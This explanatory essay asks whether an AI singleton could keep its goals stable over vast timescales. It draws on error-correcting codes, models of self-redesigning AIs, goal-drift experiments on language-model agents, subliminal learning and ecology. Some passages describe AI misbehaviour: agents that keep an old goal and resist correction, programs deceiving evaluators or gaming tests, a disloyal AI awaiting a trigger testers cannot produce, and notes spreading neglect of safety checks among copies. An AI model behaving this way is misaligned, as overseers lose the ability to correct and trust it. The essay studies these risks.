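Error-correcting codes can find and repair errors with much less storage than voting needs. Each extra bit depends on many bits of the message, so the pattern of mismatches shows where the error is. Ten extra bits are enough to find and repair any single error in a block of 512 bits.

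In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved how far this can go. If a channel flips each bit with probability $p$, codes exist that make the probability of a wrong message as small as one likes, provided that the message is long enough and makes up less than a fraction

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

of the bits sent. With an error rate of 1%, this fraction is about 92%, so a little under 9% of extra data is enough. Storing everything three times adds 200% and still leaves about three errors per 10,000 bits. The theorem does not say how to build such codes, but the best modern ones come close to the limit.

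Computation is harder to protect than storage, because each step can introduce an error that later steps build on. In the 1950s, John von Neumann proposed carrying out each step several times on different hardware and passing the most common result to the next step. Extra hardware reduces the error rate exponentially, so the amount needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A computation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much extra hardware per step as one of a million. This works only if the basic components are already fairly reliable.

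### Storing a petabyte for a billion years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply these results to the distant future in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would let an institution preserve complex goals without losing any information. The institution could store whole minds that understand those goals, use error correction to fix small faults, and keep copies at many sites in case of larger ones. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the information.

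The report links to an estimate of what this would take for a petabyte of data (about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits) kept for a billion years. The estimate assumes that each bit in a computer's memory flips with probability 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per day, and that the system takes a majority vote once a day and corrects the bits in the minority.

| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
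| 1 | Each bit has only about a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million wrong bits in the whole petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is correct |

Earthquakes and accidental deletions can destroy all five copies if they are in one place. The estimate therefore puts five copies at each of five sites, for a total of 25 petabytes. It assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day and that staff or machines restore a lost site within a day. The probability that all five sites fail on the same day is then 10<sup>−15</sup>, which gives a 99.96% chance that at least one site is always working.

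Using 25 times as much storage for everything would be a heavy burden, but a singleton could reserve this protection for the files that define its goals and control its copying, and accept occasional errors in other data, such as weather records. The calculation also assumes a working civilization that supplies power and replaces old hardware, since a hard drive left alone for a billion years would lose its data however good the error-correcting code was.

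### How long a successful mutant would take to appear

Suppose a singleton has $N$ copies and replaces all of them each generation. Each new copy has a probability $\mu$ of a useful mutation, where "useful" means that it helps the copy leave more descendants, whether or not it helps the singleton. Most such mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. As in Yudkowsky's argument about slow evolution, one with a small advantage $s$ spreads through the population with a probability of about $2s$. The average waiting time for a mutation that spreads is therefore

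$$T = \frac{1}{N \times \mu \times 2s} \text{ generations}$$

Suppose there are a billion copies, useful mutations occur once per 10<sup>12</sup> copies ($\mu$ = 10<sup>−12</sup>), and each gives an advantage of 3%. A useful mutation then appears about once every thousand generations, and one that spreads appears about once every 17,000, or about 46 years if a generation lasts a day. If $\mu$ is instead 10<sup>−30</sup>, the wait for one that spreads is about 10<sup>22</sup> generations, which at one a day is more than a billion times the present age of the universe.

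The smaller value of $\mu$ is easy to reach in theory. At the memory error rate from the storage estimate, storing nine copies of each bit and taking a daily majority vote would reduce the chance of any wrong bit in a petabyte to less than 10<sup>−36</sup> per day. Only a tiny fraction of those errors would be useful to the AI copy that had them.

The formula assumes that the population size, the mutation rate and the advantage stay constant. It also assumes that the copies compete freely, that one mutation is enough, and that mutations are rare enough not to compete with each other. It leaves out the time a successful mutation takes to spread. With a 3% advantage, spreading to half of a population of a billion copies takes about 700 generations. A very large advantage changes the result more. A copy that escaped control and kept doubling, like the nanobot with the broken circuit in Bostrom's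 example, would be much less likely to disappear by chance. The waiting time would then be close to $1/(N\mu)$, or about a thousand generations in the first case and 10<sup>21</sup> in the second.

### Errors that are not independent

All these very small probabilities come from multiplying the chances of separate failures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Forethought considers independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not for larger events, such as a meteor that hits a computer and affects all its bits at once.

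An event that destroys every site at once can account for most of the risk, even if it is very rare. In the storage estimate, the chance of losing all five sites by coincidence is about 0.04% over a billion years. Suppose a single event, such as a faulty update sent to every site, also has a one-in-a-trillion chance per day of destroying them all. The total chance of loss over the same period rises to about 31%, and adding a sixth site that receives the same update does not reduce it. Using different hardware and software at each site would help, as would updating one site at a time.

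Forethought replies that large failures, such as an earthquake or a system crash, are usually easy to notice and so get repaired, whereas a mutation is dangerous because it can stay hidden until it matters. This reply works for earthquakes, but some computing errors are also hidden. DSHR's Blog (2021), which covers digital storage, describes Facebook's work since 2018 on silent data corruption, in which a computer produces a wrong result without warning. If this happens before the system makes its redundant copies, the copies will all agree on the wrong value and every later vote will confirm it.

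It is also hard to test whether a system is as reliable as its designers calculate. The same blog gives the example of a storage system that should have a 50% chance of preserving every bit for a century. Confirming this in one year would cost about a thousand times as much as the system. A singleton could run longer and larger tests, but no practical experiment could directly confirm an error rate of 10<sup>−30</sup>. The singleton would have to rely on its model of how errors arise, and a mistake in that model could easily matter more than the errors it predicts.

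The checking machinery can fail too. Lafond and colleagues describe a long experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in which one population's mutation rate rose 150-fold after about 25,000 generations because a mutation had damaged a gene that prevents copying errors. Such a mutation can spread along with the beneficial mutations it helps to produce. If a similar failure spread through a singleton's billion copies and raised $\mu$ from 10<sup>−30</sup> to 10<sup>−12</sup>, the wait for a successful mutant would drop from 10<sup>22</sup> generations to 17,000.

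Von Neumann's method partly solves this problem because it repeats the voting circuits as well as the calculations, so it needs no perfect checker. A singleton could also make copying impossible unless a check is working, as in Yudkowsky's proposal for encrypted nanodevices. But it would have to maintain every layer of protection even when the others seemed sufficient, which cells do not reliably do. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* explains that selection acts on the total error rate, so an improvement in one repair system can weaken the selection that maintains another.

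### Faults that spread outside the protected code

Real prions, the misfolded proteins that gave Yudkowsky's hardware errors their name, spread without any change to the gene for the protein, so copying DNA accurately does not stop them. Something similar could happen among AIs that share notes or instructions. Suppose one copy writes a note that leads its readers to neglect a safety check and to pass the note on. Every copy's program could still match the master file exactly while a heritable difference spread through the population. Full copying fidelity covers everything one copy passes to another, but an error-correcting code protects only the data it encodes.

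Forethought accepts that something like a computer virus could arise by accident, because different copies work in different contexts and receive different information. It expects an institution to make this very unlikely by resetting its AIs often and watching for faults that replicate. Resets would erase the harmful note from each copy's memory, but they would also have to cover the shared files, or the copies would read the note again.

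### Whether error correction works at higher levels

Some critics of the lock-in argument object that a method that works for bits may not work for everything built on top of them. Computers already need different protection at each level. Redundant copies repair flipped bits and checksums catch damaged network packets, but neither stops a malicious program that arrives intact, so people also use antivirus software. Antivirus software, in turn, will not find a backdoor in a neural network, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. Errors become harder to define and to correct at each higher level.

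The critics add that a system cannot track all the effects of its own operation. Monitoring one component requires several others, which have side effects of their own. A small effect may also grow into a large one before the monitors detect it. The critics conclude that no combination of error-correction methods can keep an advanced AI safe in the long run.

Forethought agrees with part of this. It says digital error correction guarantees only correct storage and execution, and it relies on other methods for the rest. An institution could reset its AIs to a well-tested state, have several copies with different histories vote on a decision, and let less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned most. The supervisors would need to prevent catastrophic actions, but they would not have to judge every action correctly.

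The critics are right that Shannon's theorem offers no guarantee about an AI's decisions. A stored bit has a correct value to check against, but a decision in a new situation often does not. If every copy has the same blind spot, a vote among them will not reveal it. Control does not require tracking every side effect, however, so the critics go too far when they call it impossible on those grounds. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking each molecule of air, because most differences between molecules do not matter. Likewise, a singleton needs to catch only the effects that could threaten its control or its goals. Whether it could recognize all of those in time is uncertain, and the mathematics of error correction does not settle the question.

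Exact copying also preserves any fault in the original. If the master file contains a backdoor or a badly chosen goal, every copy will have it, and error correction will undo any accidental improvement. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts that digital systems could preserve their values almost perfectly and regards this as a danger. It suggests adding random noise to an AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or building in regular restarts. It acknowledges that the restarts would fail against an AI that could modify its own architecture, and a singleton could probably do this.

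Error correction could therefore make random copying errors a negligible source of rivals, if the singleton also guarded against faults in its checking systems and causes that corrupt many copies at once. It would always have an accurate record of its original goals to compare itself with. But the AIs that act on those goals also have to learn, and what they learn can change what they pursue, even if they process it correctly and no copying errors occur.

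## Change that comes from learning and self-redesign

Whether learning changes an AI's goals depends partly on how the AI stores them. Forethought considers it possible that an AI's goals could be stored separately from the rest of its thinking, so that learning would never change them. In people, however, goals seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AI built the same way might sometimes change its goals when it learned something.

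Forethought lists four things that change people's goals: ageing, social pressure, physical conditions such as hunger, and new information or arguments. An AI's designer could probably leave out the first three. New information is harder to leave out, because an AI that never responded to it would be useless for most work.

Copies with different experiences may also change in different ways. Suppose the mine manager and the contract negotiator from the earlier example both have instructions to treat people fairly. The manager finds that disputes stop when everyone gets an equal share, and the negotiator finds that trade depends on keeping promises. Years later they face a case in which keeping a promise means giving people unequal shares, and they disagree about what is fair. Neither copy has made an error, and both still have the original instruction intact. If each trains new copies, those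 copies inherit its view of fairness.

### When the terms of a goal change meaning

Even a goal stored in a separate, perfectly preserved file has to refer to things in the AI's model of the world. The set of things that model contains, such as atoms, people or countries, is called an ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when the AI adopts a better model and its goal no longer clearly refers to anything in that model. Forethought takes the term from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc.

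For example, an AI might have the goal of protecting every person, in a world where each person has one body and one life. Then someone invents a way to copy a mind onto a computer. The copy could count as the same person, a second person or no person at all, and the file that stores the AI's goal does not settle which. If one branch of the singleton gives copies full protection and another deletes them to free memory, the two branches have different goals in practice, although their files are identical.

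These crises are not always serious. People kept using chairs after learning that solid objects are mostly empty space. New information can also make copies more alike, as when two explorers with different wrong maps both correct them. Forethought allows that institutions that take philosophy seriously might converge on similar behaviour, for instance if there are moral facts to discover. Learning would then make the copies more alike, although it might still move them all away from their original goals.

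A singleton may fail when conditions change if it stops learning, but continuing to learn or building successors produces variation that error correction cannot remove.

### A singleton that stands still

Forethought is especially confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could do that while stagnating completely. An institution that gave up new technology and economic growth would rarely face a dilemma it had not already considered. If an argument kept disturbing its AIs, the institution could use weak AIs to recognize and block it. If it had to decide a question that its AIs could not safely think about, it could settle for an option that was good enough.

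Natural disasters would be a smaller threat to such a singleton than to people. Diseases do not infect machines, and large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the sky with dust. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Forethought cites a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. At that rate, a civilization would have a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. If the risk to a singleton were a hundred times smaller, its chance would be 99%.

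Complete stagnation would be hard to achieve, because other people would have to stop learning too. Dissidents who kept learning would have unlimited time to look for a weakness in a defence that never changed. The singleton could ban research, but to enforce the ban it would have to recognize kinds of research that its designers had not thought of. It would be safest if it stopped learning only after gaining an enormous lead, and if it denied everyone else the computers and laboratories they would need to catch up. Even then, it would have to keep updating its maps and schedules as mines ran out and rivers changed course, but learning new facts of such a familiar kind seems unlikely to change anyone's goals.

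A singleton willing to accept the drawbacks could therefore last for millions of years without changing, but not for billions of years on Earth. Forethought expects complex life on Earth to die out in one or two billion years and the Sun to consume the planet in seven or eight billion. A singleton that stopped developing technology before it could leave Earth would be destroyed with the planet.

### Harris's tree of programs

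In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris (2026) models the other option, in which AIs keep designing their successors. Biological mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. The range of possible designs is enormous. Harris calculates that the number of different programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

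Harris represents the possible programs as nodes on an endless tree. It starts from one root program, and arrows lead from each program to the successors it might design. The arrows never lead back, so no program appears twice. The design probability $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program *m* produces program *n*, given that it produces a successor at all. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to the descendants of *m*. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, then

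$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm} f_m \, y_m(t)$$

In this model, people control fitness by deciding whether to run a successor, but the program determines the probability of each successor design.

A program's own fitness does not show how well its line will do in the long run, because its successors may be much better or worse. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent. If one unit of program *n* has $Z_n(s)$ units of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is

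$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

This is the factor by which the line multiplies in an average generation over the long run. For some trees the limit does not exist, because the growth rate keeps swinging between high and low values over longer and longer periods. Harris then uses the upper and lower limits.

A small tree shows the difference between fitness and the lineage exponent. Suppose the root has a fitness of 1 and designs program A half the time and program B half the time. A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit of the root, the amounts are:

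| Generation | A and its descendants | B and its descendants | Share of A's line | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 43% | 1.57 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 27% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 128 | 1% | 1.99 |

One unit of A has three units of descendants in every later generation. The *s*-th root of 3 approaches 1 as *s* grows, so A's lineage exponent is 1. One unit of B has $2^{s-1}$ units of descendants after *s* generations, which gives an exponent of 2. The root's exponent is also 2, because B's line eventually makes up nearly all of the root's descendants.

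Harris proves that a lineage exponent can never increase from a program to its descendants. If the exponents exist, any line with a lower exponent than the root's shrinks to a negligible share of the population. This happens to A's line even though A was the fittest program in the tree.

### What locking changes

Average fitness in the small tree falls from 2 to 1.25 before it recovers. Harris shows that without further assumptions it need not recover. If each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is less fit than the last, fitness can fall toward zero forever. Fisher's fundamental theorem, a classic result in biology, says that average fitness never falls if there is selection but no mutation, but AIs that redesign themselves are very far from meeting that condition.

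Harris's main result depends on a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If the fitness programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit. The share of programs with fitness close to the limit approaches 100%, and so does the share of locked programs.

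In the small tree without locking, A's high fitness lasted one generation and B's line won. Locking reverses that result. Suppose each program now produces locked copies of itself 10% of the time, and the root program designs A 45% of the time and B 45% of the time. The locked copies of A have a fitness of 3, so they triple every generation. They make up about 89% of the population in generation 10 and 99.8% in generation 20.

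A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that each program have a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. Average fitness can then keep rising and falling forever, although its long-run geometric mean cannot fall below η times the maximum. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program may be so fit, even with locking, that its descendants vastly outnumber all earlier programs, and most of those descendants may have a fitness of zero. Programs of very low fitness can therefore repeatedly make up a large part of the population.

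η-locking does not guarantee that a singleton will stay the same, even though nearly the whole population ends up copying itself without redesign. The theorem is about fitness, and programs with the same fitness can have different goals. The winning programs can also keep changing. In one of Harris's examples, successive designs have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Locked copies of each design eventually lose to locked copies of later ones, so the mix of programs keeps changing even as average fitness approaches 1.

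Harris leaves out communication, coalitions and strategic behaviour among AIs, and assumes that programs do not adjust their designs in response to other AIs or people. Because the model arranges programs in a tree, two programs cannot merge their code, and a later program cannot bring back parts of an abandoned one. The model also tracks proportions instead of individual copies, so a rare type never disappears by chance. These omissions make it a poor forecast of any real population, and its theorems are more useful for showing that self-redesign does not automatically favour improvement or stability.

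### If the singleton allocates the resources

People set the fitness function in Harris's model, but under a singleton, the singleton would set it. It could give resources only to exact copies of an approved program. Unauthorized designs would then have a fitness of zero, and variation would end unless a program found resources of its own. The singleton would be choosing not to change, and it would lose any improvements the new designs could have brought.

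A singleton that wanted to improve would have to judge new designs, some of which might deceive it. Harris examines a case in which fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and programs inherit the two independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both parts reach their maximum. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still game the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people. It would help that a singleton could inspect its successors' code much more closely than people can, but selection would still favour designs that exploited any flaw in its judgment.

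Harris also warns that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, a population may be unsafe even when almost every program in it is excellent. For a singleton, the bad program might be one design that could gain independent resources, much like Nick Bostrom's nanobot with the broken circuit.

Self-redesign raises another difficulty. Harris's theorems assume a fixed fitness function, but each new version of the singleton would allocate resources according to its own goals. A small change in those goals would affect how it judged the next version, and nobody outside could correct the change. If each redesign had a 1% chance of changing the singleton's goals, the chance of keeping them through 500 redesigns would be less than 1%. But the singleton might not redesign itself many times. Forethought expects technology to stop causing new changes once a civilization has invented everything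 important, and the singleton might have no reason to redesign itself after that.

### Keeping an unchanged original

Forethought's answer to the dilemma is to let some AIs learn while others stay the same. Besides resetting and supervising its AIs, an institution could start a fresh copy of a stored original mind whenever it faced an important or unfamiliar decision. The copy would learn only what it needed to judge that case. An institution could supervise even research. An AI might spend years on a problem while supervisors who had spent much less time on it approved each new design.

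The institution would also need a way to tell drift from a sensible response to new facts. Forethought suggests three signs of drift. An experienced AI may openly contradict a clearly stated goal. It may have reached a conclusion that a less experienced version would confidently reject after hearing an accurate summary. Or its judgment may depend on something that should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. To check for the third sign, the institution could brief several fresh copies in different ways and compare their answers.

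Forethought prefers to have a complex goal interpreted in one place. Supervisors would then check only whether other AIs intended to follow that interpretation, which is easier than checking whether each had exactly the right values. An AI that was unsure could ask. A mistake in the central interpretation would affect everyone, so Forethought suggests having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

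These measures would catch many kinds of drift, but after a million years of change, the fresh copy might have to learn so much to understand a case that it would no longer be fresh. If it learned less, it would have to trust a summary written by the experienced AIs it was meant to check. This would be less of a problem for a singleton that changed slowly, because the copy would need less briefing.

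Testing has limits too. The institution could put copies of an AI through simulated crises and look for signs of disloyalty in their behavior and internal computations. But a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Examining the information that changed an AI's goals might also change the testers' own goals. Forethought proposes extra supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, and tools that detect a change of goals without exposing the supervisor to its cause. It thinks an institution could more likely than not eliminate practically all internal drift, but admits that it cannot identify and rule out every source.

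### Goal drift in language-model agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in AI agents built on language models by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent one goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed the agent toward the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure.

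All four models drifted from their goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the profit goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions. Instructions that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting.

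In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted during 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had each model continue from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had drifted. Across ten runs per model, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash picked up the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to the original goal, while both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble doing so.

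This result is relevant to resets because each new model was much like a freshly reset copy. It had not drifted, and its instructions still contained the correct goal. Even so, the record of another agent's behaviour was enough to change what several of the models did. A harmful note that survives a reset in shared files could have a similar effect.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions after 15 rounds and left its earlier actions in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal. An agent that sticks to its past behaviour may resist correction as well as pressure.

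The effect depends on the task. When the agents had to order patients in a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task may have been simpler because it mainly required sorting a list. Both studies gave the agents a goal in a prompt and a choice between two options, which is very different from testing values that a mature AI has held for centuries. The improvement between the two studies suggests that better design can prevent at least the simpler kinds of drift, but it does not provide a rate of drift that anyone could extrapolate to a million years.

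### Traits passed on through training data

AIs can also acquire traits from training data that seem unrelated to them. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "teacher" model with some preference produces data and a "student" model trains on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, told a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything else and trained students on 10,000 of the remaining examples. In one set of runs, the probability that a student mentioned wolves when asked about its favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

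Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. Leaving out the introductory instructions that the student had seen in training reduced the 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computation because it trains only a small addition to the weights. They concluded that LoRA was responsible for the effect.

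Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, where preferences passed on even when they trained all the weights. They also tested whether the teacher and student had to be the same model. For each pairing, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did:

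| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

All four shares were well above chance. Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak, at least when the student trains on lists of numbers. A singleton whose AIs all came from one original would be in the first row, where traits spread most easily. However, most of these experiments used small models and preferences for animals. The longer training that gave the strongest transfer between different Pythia models also made the students worse at language.

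Harmful behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give bad advice or other harmful answers on a narrow subject, then used them to train student models on harmless material. With Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave coherent but harmful answers 83% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. Their students did so 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the training method. When the students were trained on mathematics problems, the rate was 25% to 32%.

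In one of these methods, the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only rated how likely each word was. The harmful behaviour still spread, and with another model it spread just as much when a filter removed every harmful answer before training. Filters may also miss the signal in ordinary writing. Gisler, He and Qiu found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that a teacher's preferences could pass to a student through accurate paraphrases of unrelated text, even when the text contradicted the preference. A singleton could not rely on reading its training data to make sure nothing unwanted was passing from one generation of AIs to the next.

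A singleton might do better by controlling which AI does the teaching. Askin and colleagues also gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, and all three training methods brought the students back close to the original model's behaviour. This worked even when the training text came from the harmful data that had misaligned them. A singleton could therefore use an unchanged original to retrain its AIs as well as to judge them. But the models in these experiments had already had extensive safety training, which may have made them easier to restore, and the researchers knew which teacher was aligned. After many redesigns, a singleton might have trouble telling which of its AIs still had the original goals, and if it chose the wrong one as a teacher, the drift would spread to all of that teacher's students.

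## When one competitor excludes the others and when several coexist

Suppose retraining or redesign has left a singleton with two types of AI that pursue different goals, or outsiders have built a second type. The new type might displace the old one, die out, or coexist with it. Ecologists have studied this kind of question for about a century, because most species live among competitors.

The usual starting point is the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species with identical niches cannot coexist indefinitely. Garrett Hardin's *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) is the standard reference, but the idea is older. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause grew protozoa in the laboratory and found that species using similar resources could not coexist. Guttenberg and colleagues argue that competitive exclusion also explains a common disappointment in artificial evolution,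 where the programs soon settle into a few types and produce nothing new. Competition among a singleton's copies could therefore make them more alike, although the winning type might not be the one the singleton wanted.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard model of two competing types in the 1920s. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of each type, then

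$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1 + \alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\left(1 - \frac{N_2 + \alpha_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a type's growth rate when it has plenty of room, and $K$ is its carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment can support when the other type is absent. The competition coefficient $\alpha_{12}$ measures how much one individual of type 2 holds back type 1, compared with one more individual of type 1. A coefficient of 1 means that the two hold back type 1 equally, and a coefficient of 0 means that type 2 does not hold it back.

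To find out whether type 2 can establish itself, suppose that type 1 has filled the environment, so that $N_1 = K_1$, and that a few individuals of type 2 arrive. Since $N_2$ is close to zero, type 2 grows at the rate

$$r_2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_{21}K_1}{K_2}\right)$$

This is positive if $\alpha_{21}K_1 < K_2$. Likewise, type 1 can grow when rare if $\alpha_{12}K_2 < K_1$. If both conditions hold, each type recovers whenever it becomes rare, and neither can exclude the other.

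The table shows the results of this test for carrying capacities of 1,000 for type 1 and 800 for type 2, with the same competition coefficient in both directions.

| Coefficient | Pressure on a rare type 2 (must be below 800) | Pressure on a rare type 1 (must be below 1,000) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 400 | Both types coexist |
| 0.9 | 900 | 720 | Type 1 excludes type 2 |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 1,200 | An established type keeps the other out |

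With a coefficient of 0.5, the populations stop changing when $N_1 + 0.5N_2 = 1{,}000$ and $N_2 + 0.5N_1 = 800$, which gives 800 of type 1 and 400 of type 2. The total of 1,200 is more than either type could reach alone, because the two use partly different resources.

With a coefficient of 0.9, a rare type 2 shrinks at 12.5% of its maximum growth rate. If that maximum is 10% a year, its numbers halve about every 55 years. The growth rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ affect how long the competition takes, but they do not appear in the test, so a type does not win just because it copies itself faster.

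When the coefficient is 1.5, whichever type arrives first can keep the other out. An incumbent could therefore hold its position against a newcomer that would have excluded it if the newcomer had arrived first. But if enough newcomers arrive together, they can reduce the incumbent's numbers and take over.

### The paradox of the plankton

Many species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in open water, live in the same lake, though only one would remain if the best competitor always excluded the others. G. E. Hutchinson (1961) asked why in *The Paradox of the Plankton*. The species share the same stirred water and need much the same minerals, which are so scarce in summer that competition should be severe.

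Hutchinson accepted the principle, which follows mathematically from its assumptions. Wherever several competitors persist together, then, at least one of those assumptions must be false. The obvious one to question is that all the species use the same resources. Algae that lived at different depths, for example, would compete less for light, so their competition coefficients would be lower. But Hutchinson doubted that this explained much in open water, because turbulence keeps moving the algae around.

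Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is, can also prevent exclusion if it favours rare types. For example, some algae need a vitamin that other species release. They cannot replace those species entirely, even if they are otherwise more efficient, because the vitamin would run short. Predators can have a similar effect if they limit the competitor that would otherwise win.

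Hutchinson's main explanation for coexistence in the open ocean was that conditions change before exclusion is complete. He compared the time one species needs to replace another with the time the environment takes to change significantly. If replacement is much faster, as with laboratory animals in controlled conditions, one species excludes the other. If the two times are similar, the community never reaches equilibrium. If replacement is much slower, as with animals that live for years, each competitor has to cope with the whole range of conditions.

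The growth-when-rare test shows how changing conditions can preserve both types. Suppose the coefficient is 0.9, but the two carrying capacities swap at regular intervals, so each type has the larger capacity half the time. A rare type then shrinks at 12.5% of its maximum growth rate in bad periods and grows at 28% of it in good ones. If the common type adjusts quickly to each change, either type grows on average when rare.

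Hutchinson saw a difficulty with this explanation. In a community that never reaches equilibrium, chance should eventually eliminate species one by one, yet fossils show the same diatoms living together in one pond for centuries or longer. Part of the answer is that a rare species can still have a large population. He calculated that an alga with one cell per litre in the top metre of a small lake would have a billion cells. It would take more than 200 million generations, or over a million years, for chance alone to give it a 1% risk of extinction. A variant that made up one in a million of a singleton's copies could also last a very long time if there were enough copies.

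Changing conditions would probably protect variants in a singleton's data centres less than they protect species in a lake. Programs can copy themselves in minutes, so competition between them could finish long before conditions changed in any important way. The singleton could also keep conditions constant.

### Diversity from a single clone

Bacteria allow a direct test of whether diversity can return after it has disappeared, because an experimenter can start with one cell. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes an experiment in which Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano did this with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They grew identical populations in small vials of broth, leaving some vials still and shaking others. Within three days the still vials contained several heritable types, which persisted for the ten days of the experiment. No new types appeared in the shaken vials.

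Still broth has more than one niche because oxygen enters at the surface and runs short below. The ancestral smooth cells live throughout the liquid. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders stick together and form a mat on the surface, where they have oxygen from above and nutrients from below. Later work found that a third type, the fuzzy spreader, forms rafts at the surface that repeatedly collapse and sink, though it had first seemed to live at the bottom.

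Rainey and Travisano also ran the growth-when-rare test, mixing the types in pairs at a ratio of about 1 to 100. The rare type gained on the common one in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, the fuzzy spreader could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. Being rare helps partly because the mat becomes too heavy and sinks when there are too many wrinkly spreaders.

Shaking also destroyed diversity that already existed. The researchers let ten still populations diversify for a week and used each to start one still and one shaken culture. The still cultures stayed diverse, while the shaken ones quickly lost most of their variety. When the researchers stopped the shaking, the variety came back. Diversity might return in the same way if a singleton removed every variant but left the niches in place.

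Occupying a niche first can keep other types from developing there. In *Immigration history controls diversification in experimental adaptive radiation*, Fukami, Beaumont and colleagues (2007) added a wrinkly spreader to vials at different times. If it arrived before the smooth ancestor, or no more than six hours after, the ancestor produced few new types. Arriving a day after the ancestor made no significant difference. The wrinkly types were about equally good competitors, so a head start of a few hours mattered more than any difference in ability. Whichever type started with a thousand times as many cells as the others dominated the surface.

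Diversity doesn't always evolve, even when niches are available. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes a study of 1,000 yeast populations in unshaken containers. About 10% of the populations evolved two stable types, one attached to the wall and the other living at the bottom.

### Lenski's long-term experiment

The best long-term evidence comes from Richard Lenski's experiment with *Escherichia coli*, which began in 1988 with 12 populations of one strain. Every day, researchers transfer about 1% of each population to fresh medium containing a little glucose. The flasks are well mixed and the bacteria have one main food, so exclusion should be about as likely here as anywhere.

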